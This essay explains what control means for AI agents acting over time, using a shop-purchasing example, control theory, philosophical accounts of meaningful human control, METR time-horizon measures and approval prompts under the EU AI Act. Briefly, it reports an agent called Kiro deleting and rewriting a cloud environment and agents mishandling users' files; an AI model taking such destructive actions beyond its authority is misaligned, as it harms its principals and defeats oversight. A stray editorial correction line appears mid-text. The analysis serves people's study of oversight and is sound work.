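# What control means for AI agents that act over time in shared environments

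## From tools to systems that act

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with limited human involvement. It may send emails, edit files, place orders or start other programs, and it can continue for hours or weeks after a person has given it the goal. Such agents reached ordinary users in the mid-2020s. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) opens with an early example, Operator, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in January 2025. Operator orders groceries and books flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

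Most software is a tool by comparison. It acts only when a person uses it, and the person then decides whether to use what it produces. A translation program does nothing between translations, and a bad translation harms nobody until someone relies on it. Deciding well about each use is mostly enough to control a tool, in the rough sense of keeping its effects in line with what people want. People don't get to decide as regularly with an agent, because many of its actions follow from its own earlier actions. It may, for example, have already sent emails by the time a person looks.

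### What makes a program an agent

The word "agent" was hard to define long before language models. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions then in use and found no agreement among them. Under several, an ordinary payroll program would have counted as an agent, which seemed wrong. In their own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it will sense later. For software, that agenda is whatever goals the designers put in.

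Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the payroll program is not an agent, because its output does not normally change what it reads next time and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A program's task does not determine whether it is an agent. A spell checker that runs on request is not one, but a spell checker that monitors typing and corrects it as the user types might well be. A thermostat also counts, since it reads the temperature, changes it and reads it again. Franklin and Graesser accepted this odd result, and conceded that a class broad enough to include thermostats is too large to be very useful.

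Later writers have mostly treated agency as a matter of degree. At a 2025 Oxford symposium described in *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert), participants placed the thermostat at one end of a spectrum, the robot vacuum cleaner a little further along and the self-driving car well beyond it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities that systems can have to different degrees, including planning, learning from results and working without outside intervention. On Chai and Railton's account, a program that only sorts images is not usually an agent, because it takes no action beyond sorting. They also observe that people still set the goals of most current AI agents. The system's freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans, which a thermostat cannot do.

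"Agent" also has an older sense, someone who acts on behalf of another with permission. The person or body the agent acts for is the principal. Kolt takes the term from economics and the common law. In the common law, agency is a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Whether software can legally be an agent in this sense is a separate question, but the word "principal" is useful either way.

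### How a current agent works

In an invented example, a shop owner hands the shop's purchasing to an AI agent for 90 days. The agent watches the stock, writes to suppliers and may place orders of up to $1,000 without asking. It takes about 200 actions a day, or about 18,000 in all, most of them as small as opening an email or comparing two prices. It also keeps notes and rereads them on later days. The owner is both the principal and the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that puts an agent to work. These roles can belong to different parties, for instance when a company runs a shopping agent for its customers.

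Such an agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot act on its own, so the software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions it requests. The harness starts each turn by sending the model a text containing the goal, a list of functions it may call, and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a function and its inputs, such as "send email" with an address and a message. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the function, adds the result to the record and sends the updated text back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. Engineers also call the functions "tools", but the word fits only partly, because a program uses them without a person deciding on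 each use.

The model retains nothing between turns except what the harness puts back into its input, and that input has a maximum length. Ninety days of supplier correspondence may well not fit, which is why the agent keeps notes. On day 60 it can take account of a late delivery on day 12 only if a note or some other record of the delivery comes back into the input.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole arrangement as

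S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the system acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. To delegate is to hand over a task together with the choice of means. The formula is only bookkeeping, but it guards against a common mistake, which is to credit or blame the model for what the whole system does. In one study that they cite, of a coding agent called SWE-agent, researchers found that the design of the commands and feedback materially shaped what the agent did. "More agentic" can likewise mean a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or an environment where more is at stake, and none of these implies the others. A weak model can hold the shop's bank password. A strong one may have no authority to act at all.

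### What changes when the system acts

Four things are true of the shop's agent that are not true of a tool.

The system chooses the intermediate steps. The owner asks for full shelves at a reasonable cost, and the agent works out which suppliers to approach, what to offer them and when to order. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the rider had to specify every action. But open instructions also leave much unspecified. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This leaves open which platforms the agent may use, when it must check with the user, and whether it may hire other agents. A user who specified everything would already have done much of the work.

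The agent also acts between human checks. An owner who checks in every evening finds that it has taken 200 actions, and the supplier may have already shipped an order it placed at ten that morning. More frequent checks help only to a point. Simon and colleagues report that participants at the Oxford symposium thought rigidly insisting on a person in the loop often defeats the purpose of using an agent.

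Another property is persistence, which means that the agent's effects last and shape what it does later. The payroll program failed this part of Franklin and Graesser's definition. If the shop's agent wrongly notes on day 5 that a supplier is unreliable, it may still avoid that supplier on day 50, when no one remembers why. The excess stock it bought is still in the storeroom and affects tomorrow's orders. Zhu and Cai distinguish several things that can persist, including the text of a conversation, a record of past episodes, a task that can resume after an interruption, and authority itself. Each needs separate attention because deleting an agent's notes, for example, does not cancel its password.

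Finally, these systems act in a shared environment, a setting such as a market, a code base or the internet that keeps its state and in which other people or agents also act. Suppliers change their prices, sometimes because of what the shop's agent did last week. Another shop's agent may buy the last pallet. The result of an action therefore depends partly on what others do, and a test of the agent in isolation can miss this. A shared environment also contains people who delegated nothing and still bear the consequences. Zhu and Cai leave them out of U for this reason, and argue that they need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

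A human purchasing manager does all four of these things too. This is largely why work on controlling AI agents borrows so much from law and management, where people have long experience of trusting others with tasks. Kolt thinks the borrowing is worthwhile but may have limits, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems whose decisions people cannot interpret and whose speed and scale no employee can match.

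### The dispute over whether AI could stay a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that warned of dangers from advanced AI. He argued that its warnings assumed a system that works out the best action and then performs it. He said a system could instead display the best action, along with its reasoning and the alternatives, and leave a person to decide and act. His example was Google Maps, which proposes a route but does not drive the car.

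The independent essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such restraint would not last. He argued that firms with agents would win because a system that must wait for a person is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. He also argued that a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or how long to keep computing will learn more and answer better, even when people only want answers from it.

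In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected very capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. Some services might act as agents within their bounds, but the collection would not need a single general agent with goals spanning every task.

Companies have since built and sold agents. Anthropic, another AI developer, released a model that can operate a computer in October 2024, three months before Operator. Early results were poor. In the original tests that Zhu and Cai cite, the best agent completed 14.41% of a set of web tasks, compared with 78.24% for people, and under 12.2% of a set of desktop tasks, compared with 72.4%. Developers kept going anyway, roughly as Branwen's commercial argument predicted. Drexler's picture has also partly held up, since today's agents are largely language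 models connected to other software and mostly work on tasks that people set. Karnofsky's proposal failed as a forecast of what firms would build, but the sales of agents don't show whether it would have been the safer course.

### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do without help comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. The 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that an agent is likely to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes. In simplified form,

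p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, b the steepness of the curve and h the horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

METR's time horizons have risen fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts its time horizon at 16 hours.

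[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled and should read: "In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives as sixteen hours."]

Sixteen hours is also the limit of the scale, since METR calls any measurement above that unreliable on the tasks it then had. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

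A sixteen-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. METR rejects reading it as the time an agent can act alone, and it does not show that an agent can safely work unattended for sixteen hours. An agent often finishes a task several times faster than a person would. It may also run for longer than its horizon. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours, when its measured horizon was far shorter.

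The tasks are also tidier than running a shop. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the original tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, very few tasks punish a mistake, and none involves another autonomous agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

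Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar, and it clearly is for purchasing. An agent that got 99.9% of its 18,000 actions right would still get 18 wrong. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's assessment of its own products, estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. It puts the rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

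It is also unclear how long the shop agent's task is. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by that measure much of purchasing is short work, repeated. But the 90 days form one long task because the notes, the stock, and the suppliers' memory of earlier dealings carry over. METR's original suite has little of this carryover because its tasks are self-contained.

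## What it means to have control

Suppose the shop owner can read everything the purchasing agent writes and can switch it off at any moment. In week six the shelves run empty because a mistaken note led the agent to avoid the only reliable supplier, and the owner noticed too late. The owner had control in the sense that the off switch worked the whole time, but did not get what the agent was there to provide.

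Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control of AI seldom define control. Other fields define it for their own purposes. In the military, it means a commander's authority over subordinates. In management, it means the process by which managers get staff to carry out a strategy, and in engineering, it means adjusting an input to make an output behave as desired. For AI agents, the main accounts come from engineering, moral philosophy, and Chin and colleagues, who propose a broader one. An agent's owner can have control under one of these accounts but not another.

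### Control as feedback

In the engineering account, control means running a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing a state, deciding, and intervening to bring the state nearer a goal. A thermostat does this, and so does the shop's agent, which counts the stock, compares the count with a target, orders the difference and counts again the next day. The loop can correct for unexplained events. If a box goes missing in the post, the next count is low and the agent orders another.

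Each step can fail. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that cuts routes using only data from its timetable app, which elderly passengers may hardly use. The shop's agent would make a similar mistake if it estimated its stock from till records, which don't show theft. It might also read the stock correctly but choose the wrong supplier, or choose the right one but order a day late.

How well can a loop do at best? The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called the number of different states a thing can take its variety, and often measured it as a logarithm, so that 64 states make log₂ 64 = 6 bits. In his set-up, a disturbance D comes from the environment, a regulator answers it with a response R, and the two together fix the outcome O. Ashby assumed that under any single response, two different disturbances never lead to the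 same outcome. It follows that

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

where V is the variety of each in bits. This is the law of requisite variety.

Suppose six things can go wrong with a day's purchasing, such as a late delivery or a jump in price, and each either happens or does not. That makes 2⁶ = 64 kinds of day. The agent has 4 responses: order as usual, order from the backup supplier, wait, or ask the owner. Even if it recognises every kind of day and always picks the most suitable response, it must use at least one response for 16 or more kinds of day. By Ashby's assumption, those days end in at least 16 different ways. In bits, 6 for the days minus 2 for the responses leaves 4, and 2⁴ = 16.

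The agent would need 64 responses to reduce the 16 outcomes to one. It may not need to reduce them, because the law limits only the number of outcomes, and all 16 may be good enough. Ashby's assumption also often fails in a shop's favour. With a full storeroom, a day with a late delivery can end exactly like a day with a punctual one. If up to 4 kinds of day can end alike under the same response, the minimum falls from 16 outcomes to 4. Spare stock can therefore reduce the number of responses the agent needs.

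The owner runs a second loop around the agent's, reading a summary each evening and changing the instructions if something looks wrong. The shortage of responses is more serious in this loop, because an owner who can only let the agent continue, change an instruction, pause the agent or stop it cannot steer 200 actions a day one by one. The arrangement works because the agent handles most of the variety itself, leaving the owner to steer totals such as the week's spending.

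The owner can also narrow what the agent may do, but then the agent can handle fewer surprises. Chin and colleagues distinguish the variety a system has in principle from the variety it will actually use. The $1,000 order limit reduces the variety the agent will use. If the usual supplier fails and the only substitute sells by the pallet at $1,400, the agent has to ask the owner, and the shelf may be empty before the owner answers. A higher limit would let the agent cope with more surprises, but it would also let the agent spend more on things the owner doesn't want. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, where alignment means that pursuing the agent's goals also serves the owner's.

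### What delay does to a loop

Timing matters as much as the choice of response. Suppose standing orders cover ordinary sales, but on Monday evening a shelf is 20 boxes short. Deliveries take five days. An agent that looks only at the shelf orders 20 boxes on Monday. On Tuesday the shelf is still 20 short, so the agent orders 20 more, and it does the same each evening until the first delivery arrives on Saturday. By then it has ordered 100 boxes to fill a gap of 20.

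The surplus now grows, and the agent cuts its orders below the usual level. Those cuts also take five days to show on the shelf, so it cuts too far. In a simple model, let g(t) be the gap on evening t and k the share of that gap which the agent orders:

g(t+1) = g(t) − k·g(t−4)

The swings die out only if k stays below about 0.35, so the agent can correct at most about a third of the visible gap each evening. If deliveries arrived by the following evening, the swings would die out for any k below 2. With a long delay and no other information, the agent must either correct slowly or overcorrect.

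The agent could solve the problem by keeping a list of what is already on order. It could then subtract the expected boxes from the gap and order 20 once. Roger Conant and Ashby argued more generally in 1970 that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates.

The owner also responds with a delay, since a bad practice that starts in the morning can continue until the evening summary. Chin and colleagues give the example of a guard who passes a door every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to work on it. More frequent checks shorten the gap, but human attention limits how often the owner can check.

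### When the controlled thing is a controller

Unlike a shelf that someone restocks, the agent changes its behaviour in response to instructions, results and its own notes. The owner is therefore trying to control something that runs its own control loop.

A delivery company is in much the same position with its drivers. It sets routes, schedules and rules, and may offer a bonus for parcels delivered, but as Chin and colleagues point out, it doesn't steer the trucks. If it counts a delivery whenever the driver scans the barcode at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the parcel and keep it. The shop's agent could go wrong in a similar way without any dishonesty. If the owner judges it by price per unit, it may buy several years' supply of batteries to get a bulk discount.

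Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study what happens to a feedback loop when the controller can alter itself while it runs. They distinguish autonomy, which is producing actions without outside help under a fixed rule, from agency, which is the authority to change the rule. By these definitions, a program that reorders whenever stock falls below 20 boxes is fully autonomous but has no agency.

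They set out five levels of agency, which are easy to apply to the shop:

1. The agent follows the 20-box rule and nothing else.
2. It keeps a memory of past sales and adjusts the 20.
3. It switches between ready-made strategies, such as reordering daily or buying in bulk, and decides when to call a forecasting program.
4. It rearranges its own procedure, for instance by dropping the price comparison or adding a second program to negotiate.
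5. It revises the objective, from full shelves to less waste.

Control engineers already know how to keep most of these changes safe one at a time. A controller can safely adjust its settings if it does so slowly enough, and it can safely switch strategies if it stays with each one long enough. Eslami and Yu argue that these limits interact. How fast a controller can safely adapt depends on how often it switches and how long its decisions take, so showing that adaptation and switching are each safe alone does not guarantee that they are safe together. Their results concern systems that engineers can describe with equations, such as vehicles and robots, and there are no such equations for a shop's suppliers.

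If the agent changes its strategy faster than the owner reviews it, the owner's corrections may be aimed at a strategy the agent has already abandoned. For example, the owner tells the agent on Tuesday evening to stop buying in bulk, but the agent had already stopped at noon and started buying from cheaper, unknown suppliers. The instruction does not affect those new purchases.

### Control as tracking and tracing

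The engineering account leaves out responsibility. A control loop can work perfectly no matter who chose its goal or whether anyone understands it. Philosophers took up this problem mainly because of weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Campaigners demanded that humans keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force and so remain morally responsible for it. The phrase won wide support, but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what it required.

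*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins its account of control by rejecting the idea that a person in the loop is enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything. A person may also influence one part of a process while the morally important part happens elsewhere, or may misunderstand what the system can do.

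One account of control adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, the theory holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from their own capacity to respond to reasons, even if it also had ordinary physical causes. On a view like this, people can still be responsible for a decision they pass to a machine if the machine's behaviour still depends on human reasons in the right way.

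Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system would behave differently if the relevant human reasons changed, and that it respond to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand it well enough, and be in the right position, to be responsible for what it does.

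Suppose the owner decides on day 40 to stop buying from a supplier that mistreats its workers. The agent tracks that reason if its orders change once it has the news, but not if it keeps buying from the supplier because of an old note that reads "best price, always reliable". The owner can't see tracking directly in a log, since orders can match a reason by coincidence. A better check is to change a reason and see whether the agent's behavior changes too. For example, the owner could tell the agent that money is tight until the first of the month and see whether its spending falls.

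#### Near and remote reasons

An agent can track some reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents a distinction that Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew for self-driving cars. Near reasons bear on the action at hand, such as braking, merging or letting a pedestrian cross. Remote reasons are the plans and values behind the whole trip, such as getting home safely rather than quickly. A car may respond well to every near reason and still drive in a way that doesn't fit the plan.

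Baum and colleagues' main example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, either because the slot has gone or because the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, and the leader cares a great deal about supervising students. In another case the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times. It has a local reason for each copy, but the leader would never have agreed to circulate confidential work so widely. In both cases the fault appears only when the whole series of actions, the trajectory, is judged together.

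The shop's agent could do the same with money. In the last week of the month it places twelve orders of $900. Each is below the $1,000 limit and is for something the shop will sell, bought at a good price. Together the orders come to $10,800, which the owner needed for the rent.

A human purchasing manager would probably have known about the rent, or would have asked. Baum and colleagues argue that people rely heavily on this when they delegate to other people. Staff learn an organisation's priorities through training and daily contact, and a manager can check their understanding by talking to them. An AI agent has not learned priorities in this way, and a conversation may not change how it behaves later. Incentives also work poorly on AI agents, since economists designed them for people with interests of their own. Baum and colleagues conclude that the principal has to state remote reasons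 explicitly beforehand, which is one purpose of a mandate.

#### Whose reasons count

The requirement that a system track the relevant reasons doesn't specify which reasons are relevant. Herman Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that they must be good reasons, rather than whatever motivates the person in charge. By this standard, an agent that faithfully acted on its owner's petty grudge against a supplier would not be under meaningful human control.

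Veluwenkamp himself sets out a difficulty with that answer. In some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, a good reason is a reason for everyone. Under these theories, if the agent refuses goods made with forced labour, it responds to a reason that applies equally to every shop owner, so its refusal can't show that this owner controls it or should answer for it. Veluwenkamp concludes that the account can't be combined with such theories if tracking is to help settle who is responsible.

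Baum and colleagues answer that these reasons come with a person's roles. The owner has reasons as a tenant who owes rent and as an employer who owes wages, and the agent should track them because they belong to the person who delegated the task. This answer preserves the link between tracking and responsibility, but only where someone occupies such a role, as Baum and colleagues accept. It is also unclear how it accounts for the reasons of people outside the arrangement, such as a supplier whom the agent drops without explanation.

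Tracing raises a more practical problem, already familiar from cars that drive themselves part of the time. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but shifts responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but overestimates the car, so neither party both understands the system and is responsible for it. A shop owner who buys a purchasing agent from a software company and ticks a box accepting all risk is in the same position as the driver.

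### Control as setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so someone who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise. Honest players don't control whether they win the lottery either, because they can't win reliably. Chin and colleagues leave what counts as plausible or reliable to the context.

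Their definition does not require control over any particular thing. A delivery company can be in control of getting parcels to customers on time even though each driver decides how to drive. If one truck breaks down, the company sends another and remains in control. If an earthquake stops most of the trucks, it has lost control of its deliveries, even if it still has authority over the drivers. Chin and colleagues therefore always ask who is in control and at what level.

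They list four requirements, and the owner needs all of them.

The owner must be able to set goals and change them later. If the shop is going to close in month three, the owner needs to replace "keep the shelves full" with "run the stock down". The owner may put off that change if the agent is hard to reconfigure, and so keep a goal that no longer makes sense.

There must also be a working control loop, and the loop must have requisite variety, enough responses for what the environment brings.

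The last requirement is that the goals of the different parts are compatible where the parts interact. It doesn't matter to the company if a driver wants to learn the guitar after work. But Chin and colleagues describe a firm where one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output. If the shop added a second agent to clear slow stock by cutting prices, the purchasing agent might take the extra sales as a sign of demand and buy more of the same stock.

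#### Losing control when no AI gains it

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, although people often picture loss of control as a machine taking it from humans. Chin and colleagues describe a case from 2011 in which two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. One program priced the book slightly below the competing copy, and the other priced its own about 27% above, so each round of updates raised both prices by roughly a quarter. Both programs did what their owners had set them to do and neither gained anything, but the owners lost the ability to sell the book.

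AI can also create more disturbance than people can handle. Chin and colleagues mention courts receiving masses of fabricated evidence and journals receiving masses of fake papers. The equivalent in the shop would be a thousand convincing false invoices in one week. The owner and staff may also forget how to buy. If the agent then fails in month ten of a renewed contract, nobody remembers which supplier gives credit or when to order for the holidays, and relearning takes weeks. Such losses don't require advanced AI, and they could add up across a whole society.

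The definition is so broad that a heater too weak for a blizzard has lost control of the room, and a patient in a coma has lost control of their life. If the term covers all of this, the finding that AI already causes some loss of control is less alarming than it sounds. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losing control need not be a disaster and that the potential for it has long existed. The broad definition lets them analyse a failed delivery and the fall of a government with the same questions, but it also means that calling something a loss of control no longer indicates how serious it is.

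The account in terms of goals can also conflict with the philosophical account when both are applied to the same shop. If the agent keeps the shelves full for 90 days by methods that nobody understands, the owner has set a goal and achieved it, but the tracing condition fails. If the agent follows the owner's reasons perfectly and a port strike empties the shelves, tracking and tracing both hold, but the owner has lost control of the goal. Tracing is more useful for deciding who should answer for harm, but the account in terms of goals is needed to judge whether the shop will have stock.

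### Whether agents need a new concept

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and that people can keep control of it by extending methods they already have. Many forms of control lie between having a person approve everything and building a machine with perfect human values. Computer security has the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor add audits and monitoring, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI. They also think firms have a commercial reason to keep control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

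This is good advice for the shop. A separate bank account with a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers and an alarm for unusual orders would prevent most of the expensive errors, and the owner can set them up without a theory of reasons.

A recent incident supports this view. Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment of one of Amazon's cloud services, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They present it as a case of an AI system resetting an organisation's goals, and add that the system had accidentally been given the authority to do so. If so, the outage would presumably have been prevented by narrower permissions, which are a very old remedy.

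The case for a new kind of control rests on the failures that ordinary controls cannot contain. The twelve orders of $900 got past the order limit and would also have got past a list of approved suppliers. A weekly cap would have stopped them, but only if the owner had thought of it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that engineers have always learned by adding a control after each failure. That works well when failures are small and tend to recur, but not when the first failure ruins the shop. It also works badly when the agent can rearrange its own procedure, because testing one arrangement doesn't test the next.

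So the continuity view seems right to begin with ordinary controls such as limits on access. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do whatever it is trying to achieve, even if no one reads its reasons correctly. But they give the agent no information about the owner's goals, which is a large omission when the agent has 90 days of choices to make. Neither side has tested its claim by comparing deployments that use only ordinary controls with ones that also spell out the principal's remote reasons.

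### Whether more control is always better

*A New Control Problem?* (2022), by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, questions the usual assumption that control over AI is good and losing it is bad. Nyholm argues that control can be direct or indirect, robust or fragile, and that its value depends on what someone controls. Self-control is usually a virtue, but control over another person is usually wrong, and slavery is the extreme case. He concludes that the more closely a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is, at least symbolically, to want complete control over it. Control over an AI system would be much easier to defend if it could count as a kind of self-control.

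The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied in *Two Remarks on the New AI Control Problem* (2023) that Nyholm's worry depends on the word "complete". People could aim for considerable but not total control. Vacek also doubted that control over another person is wrong by default. An employer who is accountable for what an employee does at work, for instance, needs some control over that work.

The purchasing agent fits Vacek's case better than Nyholm's. It has no face or body, so controlling it hardly resembles slavery, even symbolically, and its owner bears the consequences of what it buys. Nyholm's question about what, or whom, someone controls is still useful, because control over a program can amount to control over people. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that uses routing and payment software to tie drivers' pay closely to the number of parcels. The better the company controls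 the software, the less freedom the drivers have, so whether that control is good depends on whether one takes the company's side or the drivers'. The drivers may form a union to win back some of that freedom.

People also have a practical reason to want less control at some levels. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a control paradox, in which people may have to give up control over details to keep it over results. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with knowledge workers, who often find the best solution to a hard problem only if their managers leave them alone. An owner who dictates every step may end up with emptier shelves than one who gives the agent some discretion, a range of choices it can make without asking.

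### What users mean by human control

Like scholars, people who use agents disagree about what control means. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared two Reddit communities that became active on 30 January 2026. One discussed OpenClaw, software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. The other discussed Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. Shi and DiFranzo collected 865 posts and 1,868 comments up to 6 February and grouped them into 698 threads.

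The study used a statistical method to sort texts into topics by the words they share, then gave each topic a theme. In the analysis that covered both communities, human control made up 55% of the OpenClaw discussion and 20% of the Moltbook discussion. Handing tasks to agents made up 35% of the first and under 1% of the second. The difference was far too large to be chance.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the communities meant different things by human control. OpenClaw users wanted permissions, spending limits, and a way to undo mistakes, which is close to the engineering account. Moltbook users worried about legitimacy, including who is really speaking when an agent posts and who is responsible for its words. Their concern is closer to tracing. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a remedy for one concern may do nothing for the other. Labeling a post as AI-written, for example, does not stop an agent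 from deleting files.

The evidence that the communities have different concerns is stronger than the evidence that they mean different things by control. The shared analysis had only three topics, none of them legitimacy, and a single analyst chose their themes. The largest theme in the Moltbook discussion, at 79%, was reliability, which fits the guardrail idea at least as well as it fits legitimacy. The legitimacy reading comes mainly from separate analyses of each community, which Shi and DiFranzo did not use for statistical comparison. The data also cover only eight days, when most of the people posting had barely begun to use the systems they were discussing.

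## Approving actions one at a time

The shop owner could set the purchasing agent to ask before every action. Under this arrangement, called action-by-action approval, a person must permit each action, or each action of a listed kind, before it happens. This keeps a routine that people already know from using tools.

Developers built some form of approval into many early agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked users to approve each action by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing the prompts with an automated check. OpenAI was more selective with its agent, Operator. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, Operator asked before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk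 tasks.

### What an approval needs

Suppose the agent asks to order 50 boxes of tea for $600. The owner can control that order by saying yes or no, but only under certain conditions. There must be an identifiable decision to make, as there is here but not when the agent slowly moves its business to a single supplier over two months. The owner also needs evidence, such as how much tea is in stock and what it usually costs, and enough time to read it. Finally, a refusal must take effect before the order does.

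Users often have poor evidence for deciding whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. Prompts usually show the command the agent wants to run, not what it will do to the files, and a short command that looks routine can start a long script.

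Outsiders can seldom tell from public documents whether an agent requests approval before or after it makes a payment. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed a record of the agent's actions, but only 6 clearly showed the point at which a person or rule could stop an action. Developers may have controls they don't describe, so the audit doesn't show how many agents lack them.

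Even a timely refusal may not stop an agent from proposing nearly the same action again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends that agents let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the owner refuses the tea order because the shop has too much tea, an agent that thinks the objection is to the supplier will ask again with a different supplier.

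### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

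These abilities depend on much the same conditions as approval. They work well for a program that scores loan applications, because each score applies to one application and a bank officer can disregard it before the bank replies to the applicant. They work less well for the purchasing agent, because a supplier may act on an order before the owner has interpreted it.

However, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Baum and colleagues say that fixing an agent's limits before it starts is arguably a form of oversight that the article allows. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more doubtful. They think the Act's oversight duties fit poorly with systems meant to work largely without people.

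The EU AI Act requires individual approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

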